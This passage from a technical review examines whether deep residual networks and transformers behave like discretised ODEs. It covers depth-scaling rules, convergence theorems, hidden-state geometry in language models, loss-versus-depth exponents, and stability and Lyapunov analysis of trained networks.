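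Yang and colleagues rejected smaller factors, down to 1/N, because these give nearby layers similar outputs, as in a neural ODE. They called this limit "redundant" and considered it a waste of depth. However, they showed that no rule of this kind works fully when each block has two or more weight matrices, as transformer blocks do.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, came to the opposite conclusion for transformers. Their rule, CompleteP, multiplies each correction by 1/N, relative to a base model with two layers, and adjusts learning rates and other settings to match. They explain the advantage with a one-dimensional block that has two weights, w₁ and w₂:

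x + N^(−α) · w₂w₁x

To keep the total change of order 1, each training update to a weight has to be of order N^(α−1). When both weights are updated, the terms in the output change that contain a single weight change are of order N^(−α) · N^(α−1) = 1/N. The term with the product of both changes is of order N^(−α) · N^(2α−2), which is smaller by a factor of N^(α−1). If α = 1/2 and the network has 100 layers, the product term is about a tenth of the single-change terms, and this ratio goes to zero as depth grows. Each block then responds to training as if its output were linear in its weights, which is called lazy learning. With α = 1, both kinds of term are of order 1/N at any depth.

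In their experiments, the learning rate and initial weight variance that worked best for a 2-layer model also worked best at up to 128 layers under CompleteP. Under the other rules, the best values changed with depth. They also trained two models with about 1.9 billion parameters each, a wide one with 32 layers and a narrow one with 179. The table shows their validation loss.

| Factor on each correction | 32 layers | 179 layers |
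|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| 1/√N | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| 1/N (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 2.330 |

CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than using no factor to reach the same loss with 32 layers, and 34.4% less with 179. Dey and colleagues tuned the settings on 2-layer models and attribute the advantage mainly to how well these settings carry over to deeper ones. So 1/√N might do as well if someone tuned the deep models directly.

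This result favours the ODE view, because the factor that worked best for training transformers in this comparison is the one Euler's method requires. It also weakens the objection that depth is wasted when neighbouring layers are similar. But a 32-layer model still had a lower loss than a 179-layer model of the same size. A good transformer of this size may therefore not be deep enough for its infinite-depth limit to describe it well.

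### An ODE behind jagged weights

CompleteP starts from independent random weights, to which the theorems about smooth weights do not apply. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved that such networks still converge to an ODE. Chizat writes each correction as an average over M units, which can be the neurons of an MLP or the heads of an attention layer:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (1/(NM)) · Σⱼ φ(xₙ, zⱼₙ)

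Here φ is what a single unit computes and zⱼₙ holds the weights of unit j in layer n. As depth grows, the states converge to the solution of

dx/ds = E[φ(x, Z(s))],

where E is the average over the distribution of units at depth s. After a fixed number of training steps, and for smooth φ, the error is of order

1/N + 1/√(NM).

The first term is the usual error of Euler's method. The second is a sampling error, like the error in estimating a population's average height from a sample of NM people. The sample size is NM because the state barely changes over a short stretch of layers, so the network evaluates all the units in that stretch at almost the same point and adds up the results. Their random differences cancel as if they were in one wide layer, so the network converges even if each layer has only one unit.

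Chizat checked this by training networks on ten random examples in ten dimensions, using a network with 1,000 layers and 1,000 units per layer to approximate the limit. After 100 training steps, 0.15/N + 0.22/√(NM) fitted the errors well, where N is the number of layers and M is the number of units per layer. The formula gives an error of about 0.024 for a network with 100 layers and one unit per layer, and about 0.004 for one with 100 layers and 100 units per layer.

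For MLP blocks with a state of dimension D, the sampling error becomes √(D/(NM)). The models of Dey and colleagues have four times as many MLP neurons per layer as dimensions, so this is about 0.09 for 32 layers and 0.04 for 179. The actual errors are these numbers times a constant that depends on the length of training and is unknown for large language models. Chizat's proof for MLP blocks also relies on clipping the gradients and covers a fixed number of training steps as depth grows, while language models train for very many steps at a fixed depth.

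Before training, the limit is the identity map, because the random units average to zero. Marion and colleagues set this case aside as trivial in 2022. Chizat shows that training makes it nontrivial and that, with the right starting variance, the units keep learning different features. The complaint about redundancy is then only partly right, because neighbouring layers have similar populations of units but the individual units differ. Factors somewhat larger than 1/(NM) also lead to an ODE, in the lazy regime. The SDE appears only when the factor reaches about 1/√(NM), where the starting noise no longer averages out.

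This changes how we should read the CIFAR-10 table above. Marion and colleagues concluded from jagged weights that a network does not discretise an ODE. In Chizat's limit, the hidden states follow a smooth curve even though the weights are jagged, because each unit keeps traces of its random initial weights. To show this, Chizat gave one unit the same initial weights in every layer and initialised all the others independently. In the trained network, that unit's weights changed gradually with depth, a pattern that plots of independently initialised weights would hide.

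The ODE view and ensemble averaging are both provably right for Chizat's networks. But the equation contains only the average effect of all the units at a given depth, so we cannot use it to determine what a particular neuron or attention head does.

This also means that checking whether the angle between successive corrections shrinks with depth cannot distinguish the two accounts. In Chizat's limit, each correction has a shared part of order 1/N and a random part of order √(D/M)/N, so their ratio does not depend on depth. With M = 4D, the random part is about half as large as the shared part, which gives an angle of about 37°. Summing the corrections of 16 neighbouring layers before measuring reduces the angle to about 10°, provided that the shared part hardly changes over those layers. If a network converges to an ODE as it deepens, the angle between single-layer corrections can therefore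 stay large, but the angle between sums over longer and longer stretches of layers cannot.

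## How closely trained networks follow smooth dynamics

The convergence theorems cover networks with particular starting weights, scalings and nonlinearities, so experiments have to test whether ordinary training leads to smooth dynamics. In an early test, Cohen, Cont and colleagues trained networks of many depths, up to 10,321 layers, and checked whether the weights behaved as the neural ODE limit requires (*Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, 2021).

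### Weights in very deep networks

Their fully connected networks follow the rule

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + δₙ σ(Aₙxₙ + bₙ),

where training sets the matrix Aₙ, the vector bₙ and the scale factor δₙ. In the usual neural ODE limit, δₙ shrinks like 1/N and the matrices approach a smooth function of depth. Cohen and colleagues imposed neither condition. They estimated how the trained weights depend on the number of layers N:

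- If δ shrinks like N^(−α), a plot of log δ against log N has slope −α.
- If the matrices are N^(−β) times a smooth function of depth, the sum of all N matrices grows like N^(1−β). The slope of its log plot therefore gives β. Random differences between layers largely cancel in this sum, so it mainly measures the smooth part.

Suppose that in a residual network with N layers, the factor multiplying each layer's update scales as N^−α and the weight matrices scale as N^−β. The neural ODE limit requires α = 1 and β = 0. "Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks" tests for smoothness by multiplying the largest difference between neighbouring layers' weight matrices by N^β. The result should approach zero as N grows if the rescaled matrices follow a continuous function of depth. The paper also splits the weights into a smooth trend and leftover noise.

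Both tasks were small. The synthetic task had 1,024 random points in ten dimensions, with targets from a 100-step recurrence. The other used handwritten digits, which an untrained convolutional network had reduced to 25 numbers each. The 10,321-layer networks were trained only on the synthetic task, and the networks trained on digits had at most 942 layers.

With the smooth nonlinearity tanh, the trained weights were smooth in depth, although nothing in the training loss encouraged this. The rescaled differences shrank like 1/√N, and removing the leftover noise did not affect the loss. But α was about 0.7 and β was 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the task. Because the matrices shrink with depth, the inputs to tanh approach zero, where tanh(z) is almost equal to z. Each correction is then roughly N^(−α−β) times a linear function of the state. As α + β is close to 1, the limit is the linear equation

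dx/dt = A(t)x + b(t).

The flow of a linear ODE multiplies the input by one matrix and adds one vector, so we could replace the whole network with that matrix and vector. The network would be unusually easy to understand, but very limited. The digit networks reached at least 99% training accuracy, and it is hard to see how a linear function of 25 numbers could do that. So even with hundreds of layers, they were probably still some way from their limit.

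In ReLU networks, by contrast, the weights had a smooth trend of order roughly 1/N, where N is the number of layers, plus noise of order 1/√N that resembled the steps of a random walk. At 10,000 layers, the noise in a single layer would be about 100 times as large as the trend. When Cohen and colleagues removed the noise from networks trained on the synthetic task, the training loss rose about tenfold.

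Weights of this kind provably lead to a stochastic differential equation when the nonlinearity is smooth. The proof does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The tenfold rise doesn't establish that the hidden states move jaggedly, because smoothing the weights would presumably also harm Chizat's networks, where the states follow a smooth curve despite jagged weights.

The convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10, had 8 to 121 blocks, compared with 50 in ResNet-152. The maximum size of one set of weights shrank only as N^(−0.1), or by about a quarter over this range, and the maximum for the other set did not shrink at all. Yet the combined size of the weights over all layers stayed about the same, so a few layers must have had large weights while most had small ones, however deep the network was. Cohen and colleagues conclude that these networks have neither an ODE nor a stochastic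 limit, because a few large jumps remain at any depth.

The networks did not use batch normalisation, which standard image classifiers use to rescale each feature across a batch of images. With batch normalisation, the size of a correction depends less directly on the size of the weights, so the exponents could differ. The convolutional blocks also apply a ReLU after the addition and a convolution on the skip path, so they do not have the plain form x + f(x). On the synthetic task, training lasted at most 160 updates.

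A later paper, *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (Cont, Rossier and Xu, 2023), keeps the three outcomes and works out what they imply for backpropagation. (It gives the two tanh values of β the other way round, 0.3 for digits and 0.2 for the synthetic task, but this makes little difference to the argument.) In the regime with noise, the sensitivity of the output to a hidden state depends on the states at all depths, so a single stochastic equation running forwards or backwards cannot describe it directly. Cont and colleagues need an auxiliary equation, which makes sensitivity harder to analyse than in an ODE, where the field's derivative along the path is enough.

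### Hidden states in language models

Weights are indirect evidence about how the hidden states move. Yizhou Liu, Kangaslahti, Ziming Liu and Gore measured the states directly in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, a 24-layer language model, and calculated the angle between hidden states at consecutive layers.

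The first and last layers turned the state by almost 90°. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between each turned it by a similar angle, about 26° (0.45 radians). For the other 0.4%, the state stopped turning early. Those that were checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the state less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The results for Qwen 2.5 and OPT models were similar, except that OPT's last layer turned the state less.

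The steps from layer to layer were small and even, as both the ODE view and ensemble averaging predict. If extra layers added new levels of abstraction, we would expect simple inputs to stop changing early and deep models to share their first layers with shallow ones, but neither happened for most tokens.

Neighbouring states can be similar even when the motion is not smooth, because each state contains all the earlier updates. If 17 updates are equal in size and all at right angles to one another, the last one turns the sum by only 14°. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes the same effect with a measure of how many distinct states a network passes through. Even if the updates of all L layers are uncorrelated, this measure is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2.

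Accumulation alone does not explain the Pythia results, though. If the updates were equal in size and at right angles, the average turn would shrink like 1/√N with depth N, so doubling the depth would reduce it by about 30%. Yizhou Liu and colleagues found that it fell by closer to half. In very deep models of this kind, the update directions must also be partly systematic. If they were completely random, steps of size 1/N would mostly cancel, and the combined effect of the middle layers would shrink as depth grew.

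### The angle between updates

Yizhou Liu and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the next to distinguish smooth motion from averaging. The angles were typically large, and neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated. They consider this inconsistent with smooth dynamics but not conclusive, because they had no reference to compare the angles with.

As a rough reference, if a state turned by 26° per layer in a single plane at constant length, consecutive updates would also differ in direction by 26°, while updates in unrelated directions would differ by about 90°. The total turning, about 570° over 22 middle layers, also suggests that the path is far from straight, since no two directions are more than 180° apart. The path could still be a smooth spiral, but each full circle would have only about 14 layers.

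Large angles are also hard to reconcile with ensemble averaging, because layers that estimate the same correction should produce updates that share a direction. Suppose neighbouring updates are at 80°, and each consists of a shared part and an independent error. The error must then be about 2.2 times as large as the shared part. Averaging over 24 layers reduces the error to about 45% of the shared part, so the estimate is still poor. Angles near 90° are equally consistent with layers mostly writing unrelated information to the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues describe.

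*Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measurement in a 48-layer transformer trained on ten billion tokens. Updates from different layers were mostly dissimilar, but those from nearby layers aligned, and the similarity faded with distance. This partly supports the ODE view, since the direction of movement has some continuity over short stretches, whereas the simplest form of ensemble averaging predicts the same similarity between any two layers regardless of distance. But if updates a few layers apart are unrelated, the path changes direction many times in 48 layers, and an ODE that followed it would have very few time steps for each bend.

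Wang and colleagues also trained looped transformers, which pass the state through the same stack of layers up to eight times. After training, the total updates from all passes but the last still pointed in similar directions. The last pass's update had little or negative correlation with the others. So sharing weights produces much steadier motion than the residual form does by itself. Both kinds of model scaled their corrections by 1/√N, where N is the number of distinct layers. This gives differences in the random starting weights more influence than the 1/N scaling of the ODE limit does. We therefore can't infer from the 48-layer result how steady the updates would be in a transformer trained with 1/N scaling.

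### Why the loss might fall like 1/N or 1/N³

In their other test, Yizhou Liu and colleagues look at how fast the loss falls as models get deeper. Suppose the best transformation of the states is a smooth flow, and a network has learned to follow it in N steps, one per layer. Each layer then has an error of order 1/N², like a single step of Euler's method. If the layers' errors are independent, they add up to about √N times one error, so the error in the final state is of order N^(−3/2). The loss is lowest at the right final state, where its slope is zero, so small errors raise it in proportion to their square. The part of the loss due to limited depth is therefore proportional to 1/N³.

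In ensemble averaging, each of the N layers estimates the whole transformation, and its estimate is scaled by 1/N. Each estimate has an error of order 1, so each layer contributes an error of order 1/N. If these errors are independent, their sum is of order √N/N = 1/√N, and the squared loss is proportional to 1/N.

Smooth dynamics can also give an error of order 1/N per layer if training is incomplete, because each layer's direction may then be wrong by an amount that doesn't depend on N.

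| | Error per layer | Error in the final state | Loss due to limited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth flow, fully trained | 1/N² | 1/N^(3/2) | 1/N³ |
| Smooth flow, undertrained | 1/N | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Ensemble averaging | 1/N | 1/√N | 1/N |

Going from 6 layers to 48 should therefore divide this part of the loss by 512 for a fully trained smooth flow, but only by 8 in the other two cases.

The exponent of 3 depends on the errors being independent. In ordinary forward Euler, neighbouring steps make nearly the same error, so the total error is of order 1/N, as in the usual error bound, and the loss falls like 1/N². Training could reduce or rearrange these errors, since each layer can learn something other than the exact field, so the actual exponent has to be determined by experiment.

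### A teacher with known dynamics

Yizhou Liu and colleagues checked the exponents with small residual networks. They trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to reproduce the output of a fixed 128-layer "teacher" network, which turned random 32-dimensional inputs into probabilities for 128 outputs.

When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, its states moved smoothly. The students' loss fell with an exponent near 1 early in training and near 3 once training converged. This supports the assumption of independent errors, at least in these networks. Students built like a more accurate ODE solver had a higher exponent, as expected if the error came from step size.

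The exponent also depended on how sharply the teacher's probabilities favoured one output. When they were very sharp, the exponent stayed near 1 even for the smooth teacher. Yizhou Liu and colleagues attribute this result to incomplete training, because the loss was still falling at the end of these runs.

When each of the teacher's layers had its own random weights, its states moved like a random walk. The students' exponent was then close to 1 whether or not the probabilities were sharp. Their middle layers turned the state by similar amounts, inversely proportional to depth, and successive updates were almost at right angles. This case resembles the language models more closely than the smooth case does.

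For real language models, Yizhou Liu and colleagues used the losses of about 200 Chinchilla training runs, which cover many model sizes and amounts of data. They fitted a formula with four parts:

loss = a/width^p + b/depth^q + c/data^r + constant.

The fitted depth exponent q was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when counting only the layers between the first and last. If the formula is right, 1.2 is six standard errors below 3 and more than two and a half below 2, the exponent that ordinary Euler errors would give. Predictions for runs left out of the fit had an average error of 0.4%.

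The formula can fit well without separating depth from width correctly. Chinchilla models get wider as they get deeper, with depth roughly proportional to width^0.67. Along that trend, a term in 1/width is proportional to a term in 1/depth^1.5, so the fit can distinguish them only using models that depart from the trend. Repeating the fit on 200 random resamples of the data gave a depth exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02. This agrees with the main estimate, but its margin is 15 times smaller, so it is unclear how precisely the data determine the exponent. Yizhou Liu and colleagues also proposed the additive formula without deriving it from first principles.

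They conclude that ensemble averaging probably explains the exponent in language models. They prefer this explanation to undertrained smooth dynamics because they want to explain the loss that remains after training has converged. But large language models train on text where one next token is often much more likely than the rest, the same condition that kept the smooth students' exponent near 1. The exponent alone therefore cannot rule out smooth dynamics, and the case against them depends heavily on the angles between updates.

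Yizhou Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same exponent and similar hidden states. They also expect the averaging to happen within groups of layers, each with a different function. To illustrate this, they gave a larger Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", disrupted the name of the building, and restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring states in two separate groups of layers helped recover the answer "Seattle". They interpret the earlier group as retrieving facts about the Space Needle and the later one as picking out the city. Averaging could explain why a group needs many layers, but we would still have to find out what each group does.

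### Zigzags from one token to the next

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) recorded hidden states while two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, worked through problems in law, science, code and mathematics. The average cosine between successive steps was about −0.4 in every case, so on average each step partly reversed the one before. This may look like further evidence against smooth motion through the layers. Anderson suggests that attention and MLP sublayers push the state in opposing directions.

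These steps run from one generated token to the next at the final layer, whereas the ODE view describes updates from layer to layer. We should also expect a negative cosine if the final states for successive tokens are nearly unrelated. If the states are h₁, h₂ and h₃, the steps are h₂ − h₁ and h₃ − h₂. Because h₂ enters the two steps with opposite signs, their cosine is about −0.5 when the states are independent. A correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring states, fading geometrically with distance, changes this to −0.4.

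The final state largely determines the next token, and successive tokens can be very different, so a weak correlation would not be surprising. Anderson's measurement therefore provides little evidence about the path through the layers, and does not separate the contributions of attention and the MLPs.

### Evidence for gradual computation

Some recent results fit the ODE view better. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), transformers of different depths learned the same synthetic task. Similarities between their layers followed much the same pattern over relative depth, and deeper models appeared to stretch the same computation over more layers. Csordás and colleagues had found something similar in two Qwen models. However, the theoretical algorithm for the synthetic task has seven distinct steps, and a network can spread these over many layers without moving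 smoothly between them. Transformers below a minimum depth also performed worse on the task.

The late layers of language models may also update the residual stream more steadily than the middle ones. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports, as Csordás and colleagues did, that updates are nearly at right angles to the residual stream in the middle layers, then become smaller and point more along it in later layers. Updates that point along nearly the same state must partly align with each other, though the alignment can be slight. If two updates each have a cosine of 0.3 with the state and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them is only 0.09.

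A more direct test is to split the steps of a trained model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, did this in released language models without changing any weights. If g(x) is the output of a group of layers, applying the group once is an Euler step of size 1 along dx/dt = g(x) − x. They replaced it with K smaller steps:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/K) · (g(xₖ) − xₖ)

Repeating the layers at full strength usually made the models worse. With two half-steps, the average score of a 28-layer Qwen3 model on 16 tasks changed as follows.

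| Layers in the group | Change in average score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| All 28 | −27.73 |

The collapse for all 28 layers is not strong evidence against the ODE view, because the first half-step there averages the starting vector with the final state and sends the result back through the whole network. On the ODE view, we should instead halve each layer's correction and apply that layer twice before moving to the next. Chen and colleagues did this to four layers of Moonlight, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Scores on five benchmarks changed by between −0.6 and +1.2 points.

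We would expect this if the corrections are small, whether or not neighbouring layers are similar, as with running networks backwards. Two half-steps with the same layer give x + f(x) + ¼f′(x)f(x), where f′ is the Jacobian of the correction f. A full step gives x + f(x), so the two differ only by a product of two small quantities.

The ODE view also does not predict that smaller steps will improve accuracy, because training adapted the later layers to the output of the full step. In a tiny network that Chen and colleagues trained as an illustration, two half-steps raised the error from 0.015 to 0.36, though repeating the layers at full strength raised it to 2.88. The gains in language models are also uncertain. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) tested a loop of this kind in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on school mathematics and from 76.0% to 76.6% on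 harder problems, but neither gain was statistically significant.

*Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) extends Chizat's ODE convergence result for random starting weights to more realistic network shapes. The result no longer requires clipping the gradients or limiting the dimension of the state relative to the number of units in each layer, but it still covers only MLP blocks and a fixed number of training steps. The error again includes the sampling term √(D/(NM)), where D is the dimension of the state and M is the number of units per layer, so weakly correlated updates do not rule out an ODE limit.

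How close a model is to that limit depends on how weak the correlation is. If neighbouring updates are 80° apart, the random part of 32 updates adds up to about 39% of the shared part, so the states would follow the smooth curve only loosely. At 37°, the angle when the random part of each update is half as large as the shared part, the figure is 9%.

In *Sliding Networks*, Zhou and Bordelon (2026) studied networks that grow while the ratio D/(NM) stays fixed instead of going to zero. Their theory and their experiments with MLPs support a stochastic limit, even though each layer still learns features as fully as it can. Whether an ODE or a stochastic equation approximates a network better can therefore depend on the network's proportions as well as on how its corrections are scaled.

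They also distinguish being close to a limit from performing well, so comparing loss or learning-rate transfer under 1/N and 1/√N doesn't show how smoothly the hidden states move. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) agrees with Dey and colleagues that 1/N makes it easier to carry learning rates over from shallow transformers to deep ones. But Wang and colleagues cite two other studies in which learning rates carried over under both rules and 1/√N gave a slightly lower loss.

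## What stability analysis explains

Stability analysis is the study of whether a small change to a network's input grows or shrinks as it passes through the layers. It can show how easily the network's output changes near a given input. To use it to learn what the network computes, we would also have to know the meaning of the directions in which changes grow.

### Conditions on the eigenvalues

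A small difference δ between two states of an ODE obeys dδ/dt = J(t)δ, where J is the Jacobian of the vector field. As in the fixed-point analysis of recurrent networks, if J is constant, a difference along an eigenvector grows only when the real part of the eigenvalue λ is positive. Haber and Ruthotto therefore call a network's ODE stable if

max Re λᵢ(J(t)) ≤ 0 at every time t,

provided that the weights change slowly enough with depth.

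The proviso matters a great deal. Take a difference with two components that obey

dδ₁/dt = −δ₁ + 10δ₂, dδ₂/dt = −δ₂.

Both eigenvalues are −1, but the second component feeds into the first, so (0, 1) becomes about (3.7, 0.4) after time 1 before dying out. If the two components swap roles after every unit of time, the difference can grow about 14-fold over each pair of units, even though both eigenvalues remain −1. Such growth requires non-normal matrices, which lack a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another.

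The nonlinearity causes another problem. In a layer of the form σ(Kx + b), the Jacobian is DK, where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ. Checking the eigenvalues of K is not enough in general, though Haber and Ruthotto reason that it is, since these slopes are never negative. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −3) and (2, −2) has eigenvalues with real part −0.5. If the second unit is nearly saturated and its slope is 0.1, the second row shrinks to (0.2, −0.2), and the real part becomes +0.4.

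Restricting the weights avoids both problems. *Deep Neural Networks Motivated by Partial Differential Equations* (2018) notes that we don't know the eigenvalues when a block has two arbitrary weight matrices, so it limits which blocks the network may use. If a block computes −Kᵀσ(Kx), its Jacobian is −KᵀDK, and the difference between two inputs can't grow under the ODE, however abruptly K changes with depth. But this guarantee is the same whatever the network has learned.

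### Why antisymmetric weights need damping

A residual network takes finite steps, and each Euler step of size h multiplies a difference along an eigenvector by 1 + hλ. The network therefore also needs

|1 + hλ| ≤ 1.

The eigenvalues that satisfy this fill a disc of radius 1/h centred on −1/h, which touches the imaginary axis only at zero.

Haber and Ruthotto want eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis, because strongly negative real parts erase the differences between inputs that a classifier needs. One way to get them is to use antisymmetric weights (Kᵀ = −K), which make the eigenvalues purely imaginary, so the ODE neither amplifies nor erases differences over time. Under Euler's method, however, every nonzero imaginary eigenvalue makes differences grow, just as the frictionless oscillator gained energy. With λ = i and h = 0.1, each layer multiplies a difference by √1.01, so it grows by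 a factor of about 1.64 over 100 layers and 145 over 1,000.

Their remedy is to add a damping term γ:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + hσ(½(Kₙ − Kₙᵀ − γI)xₙ + bₙ)

Where the slope of σ is 1, this shifts every eigenvalue left by γ/2. The table shows how much damping 100 layers with h = 0.1 need, and how that damping affects a difference that does not rotate.

| Eigenvalue before damping | Growth over 100 layers without damping | Smallest γ/2 that stops the growth | Share of a non-rotating difference that remains |
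|---|---|---|---|
| i | 1.64 times | 0.05 | 60% |
| 2i | 7.1 times | 0.20 | 13% |
| 5i | 70,000 times | 1.34 | less than 0.0001% |

A network with both fast and slow rotations can therefore lose information if it uses the same damping constant for all of them. Haber and Ruthotto also propose replacing Euler's method with solvers that need no damping.

This analysis explains less about generalisation than about training. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) calls stability necessary but not sufficient for a network to generalise well. It is doubtful that stability is even necessary if it means that differences between inputs can never grow. Two images just either side of a decision boundary need different labels, so the layers have to move them apart unless the readout is very steep.

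### Where small changes grow

To find out where a trained network amplifies changes, we can measure its finite-time Lyapunov exponent at each input x:

λ(x) = (1/N) · log σ_max(J_N ⋯ J₂J₁)

Here Jₙ is the Jacobian of layer n at the state x reaches there, and σ_max is the largest singular value of the product. This value is the largest factor by which the N layers can stretch a small change to x. An exponent of 0.1 over 50 layers means a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The corresponding singular vector is the direction in which a small change grows most.

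In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023), Storm, Linander and colleagues mapped these exponents for fully connected tanh networks without skip connections, so their results are not about residual networks. One task was to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. In narrow, deep networks, the largest exponents formed a ridge along the circle, and in the deeper ones the direction of greatest stretching pointed straight across it. The total stretching on the ridge levelled off as they added layers. They explain that a network only has to stretch the gap between neighbouring training points of opposite classes until their outputs differ by about 1.

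This kind of stretching also weakens the guarantee that the network stays close to an ODE. To move two points from 0.01 apart to 1 apart in one unit of time, an ODE needs a Lipschitz constant L of at least ln 100, or about 4.6. Sander and colleagues' bound on the gap between a network and its ODE includes the factor (e^L − 1)/L, which is about 21 for L = 4.6, compared with 1.7 for L = 1.

Storm and colleagues also trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons on handwritten digits, and it reached 98.88% accuracy. The exponents were small or negative for typical examples of each digit and larger for images that fell between these groups. Images with larger exponents had higher error rates, and ten networks trained from different starting weights were less certain about them. When the researchers changed a 9 step by step into a 4, the exponent rose towards the boundary between the two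 digits and fell again beyond it.

So the exponents identify sensitive inputs without using the correct labels, but they don't explain why the boundary between 4 and 9 lies where it does. The ridges also faded as the networks got wider, although wide networks still classified well. Storm and colleagues suggest that a wide network can separate the classes by spreading the inputs over many dimensions, in which case training the readout alone might be enough. In their two-dimensional task, networks with random hidden layers improved with width, but full training gave a lower error.

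### When the ridge marks the boundary

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out when a ridge should appear at all. They consider two equally common classes whose inputs follow round normal distributions with standard deviation s and means a distance d apart. Let r be an input's distance from the boundary, with a sign for the side it is on, and let α = d/s². The best possible classifier gives one class the probability

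p = 1/(1 + e^(−αr)).

Its slope, α·p(1 − p), is largest at r = 0, so the probabilities always have a ridge on the boundary. One step earlier, at the logit (the score that the network turns into a probability), the result depends on the training loss. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the best logit is αr, which has the same slope everywhere. Under squared error with targets of −1 and 1, the best score is tanh(αr/2), which is steepest at the boundary. For s = 1 and d = 4, the stretching factors are:

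| Where we measure | At the boundary | One standard deviation away | At a class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Score, squared error | 2 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| Logit, cross-entropy | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three have the same decision boundary, but the cross-entropy logit has no ridge. Storm and colleagues used squared error with targets of ±1 for their circle task, which is the favourable case.

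With three or more classes, even the probabilities can behave differently. Panahi and colleagues study classes whose means are all equally far apart. The most stretched direction still points straight across the boundary between two classes, but the amount of stretching there can be at a minimum instead of a maximum, depending on the class probabilities at that point.

In hidden layers, a ridge provably appears under two extra conditions. The stretching that the readout uses must decrease away from the boundary, and the rest of the stretching must not mask this decrease. A hidden layer can stretch inputs strongly in a direction that the readout ignores, which raises the exponent without bringing the input any closer to a different answer. In an experiment with two crescent-shaped classes, fine-tuning concentrated a network's hidden stretching much more around the boundary but hardly changed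 its accuracy. A network can therefore gain or lose a hidden ridge while classifying about equally well.

A different limitation of the exponent of the probabilities is that its ridges describe the function the network computes but give no information about how the layers compute it. The product of all the Jacobians is the derivative of the whole network, so two networks that give the same probabilities for every input have the same ridges, even if their layers work in completely different ways. (The exponents themselves differ by a constant factor if the networks have different depths.)

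### Stretching in language models

Measurements on language models describe the layers themselves. Farid followed two small Pythia models through training, one with 6 layers and 70 million parameters and the other with 12 layers and 160 million. For each layer, Farid estimated the largest factor by which it stretches a small change, and divided this by the growth of the state itself. A second number, the coherence, compares the stack with its layers:

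κ = log σ_max(whole stack) / Σₙ log σ_max(layer n)

If the direction that each layer stretches most is also the one that the next layer stretches most, κ is 1.

| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of single layers, beyond the growth of the state | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
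| Coherence κ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Training made individual layers much more expansive. With an exponent of 2.32, a typical layer of the smaller model stretches some direction about ten times as much as it stretches the state, compared with about twice before training. The stack as a whole changed far less. In the larger model, the stack can stretch a change about 1,000-fold, but it would stretch it more than ten-trillion-fold if the most stretched directions lined up across layers.

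A tenfold stretch doesn't fit the ODE view, which predicts that each layer's Jacobian is the identity plus a small matrix. But that figure is for the most stretched direction among thousands, in models with few layers, and Farid used only eight prompts of 16 tokens.

Farid concludes that the stretched directions of consecutive layers become less aligned. These directions can be poorly aligned even when neighbouring layers do the same thing. Suppose 12 identical layers each add ten times the second component of the state to the first. Each layer stretches some direction about tenfold, but their effects add instead of multiplying, so the whole stack stretches it only about 120-fold and κ is 0.17. Farid leaves open whether κ predicts how well a model withstands disturbances.

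Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians came in complex pairs, which they interpret as rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. This is weak evidence of a learned mechanism, because random matrices have mostly complex eigenvalues too. A matrix of independent normal random numbers the size of Llama's Jacobians (4,096 rows) has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex.

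The other comparisons are more informative. One measure, self-alignment, is the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 near the end. The skip connection accounts for much of this increase, because without it self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth.

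They also divided the size of the correction's Jacobian by that of the full layer's, measuring size as the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ratio fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones, but it would be close to zero if each layer were a small Euler step. A few strongly stretched directions can dominate this measure, but the result agrees with Farid's. In untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues beyond the first layer clustered near 1, as they would for small steps, so training moved the model away from this pattern.

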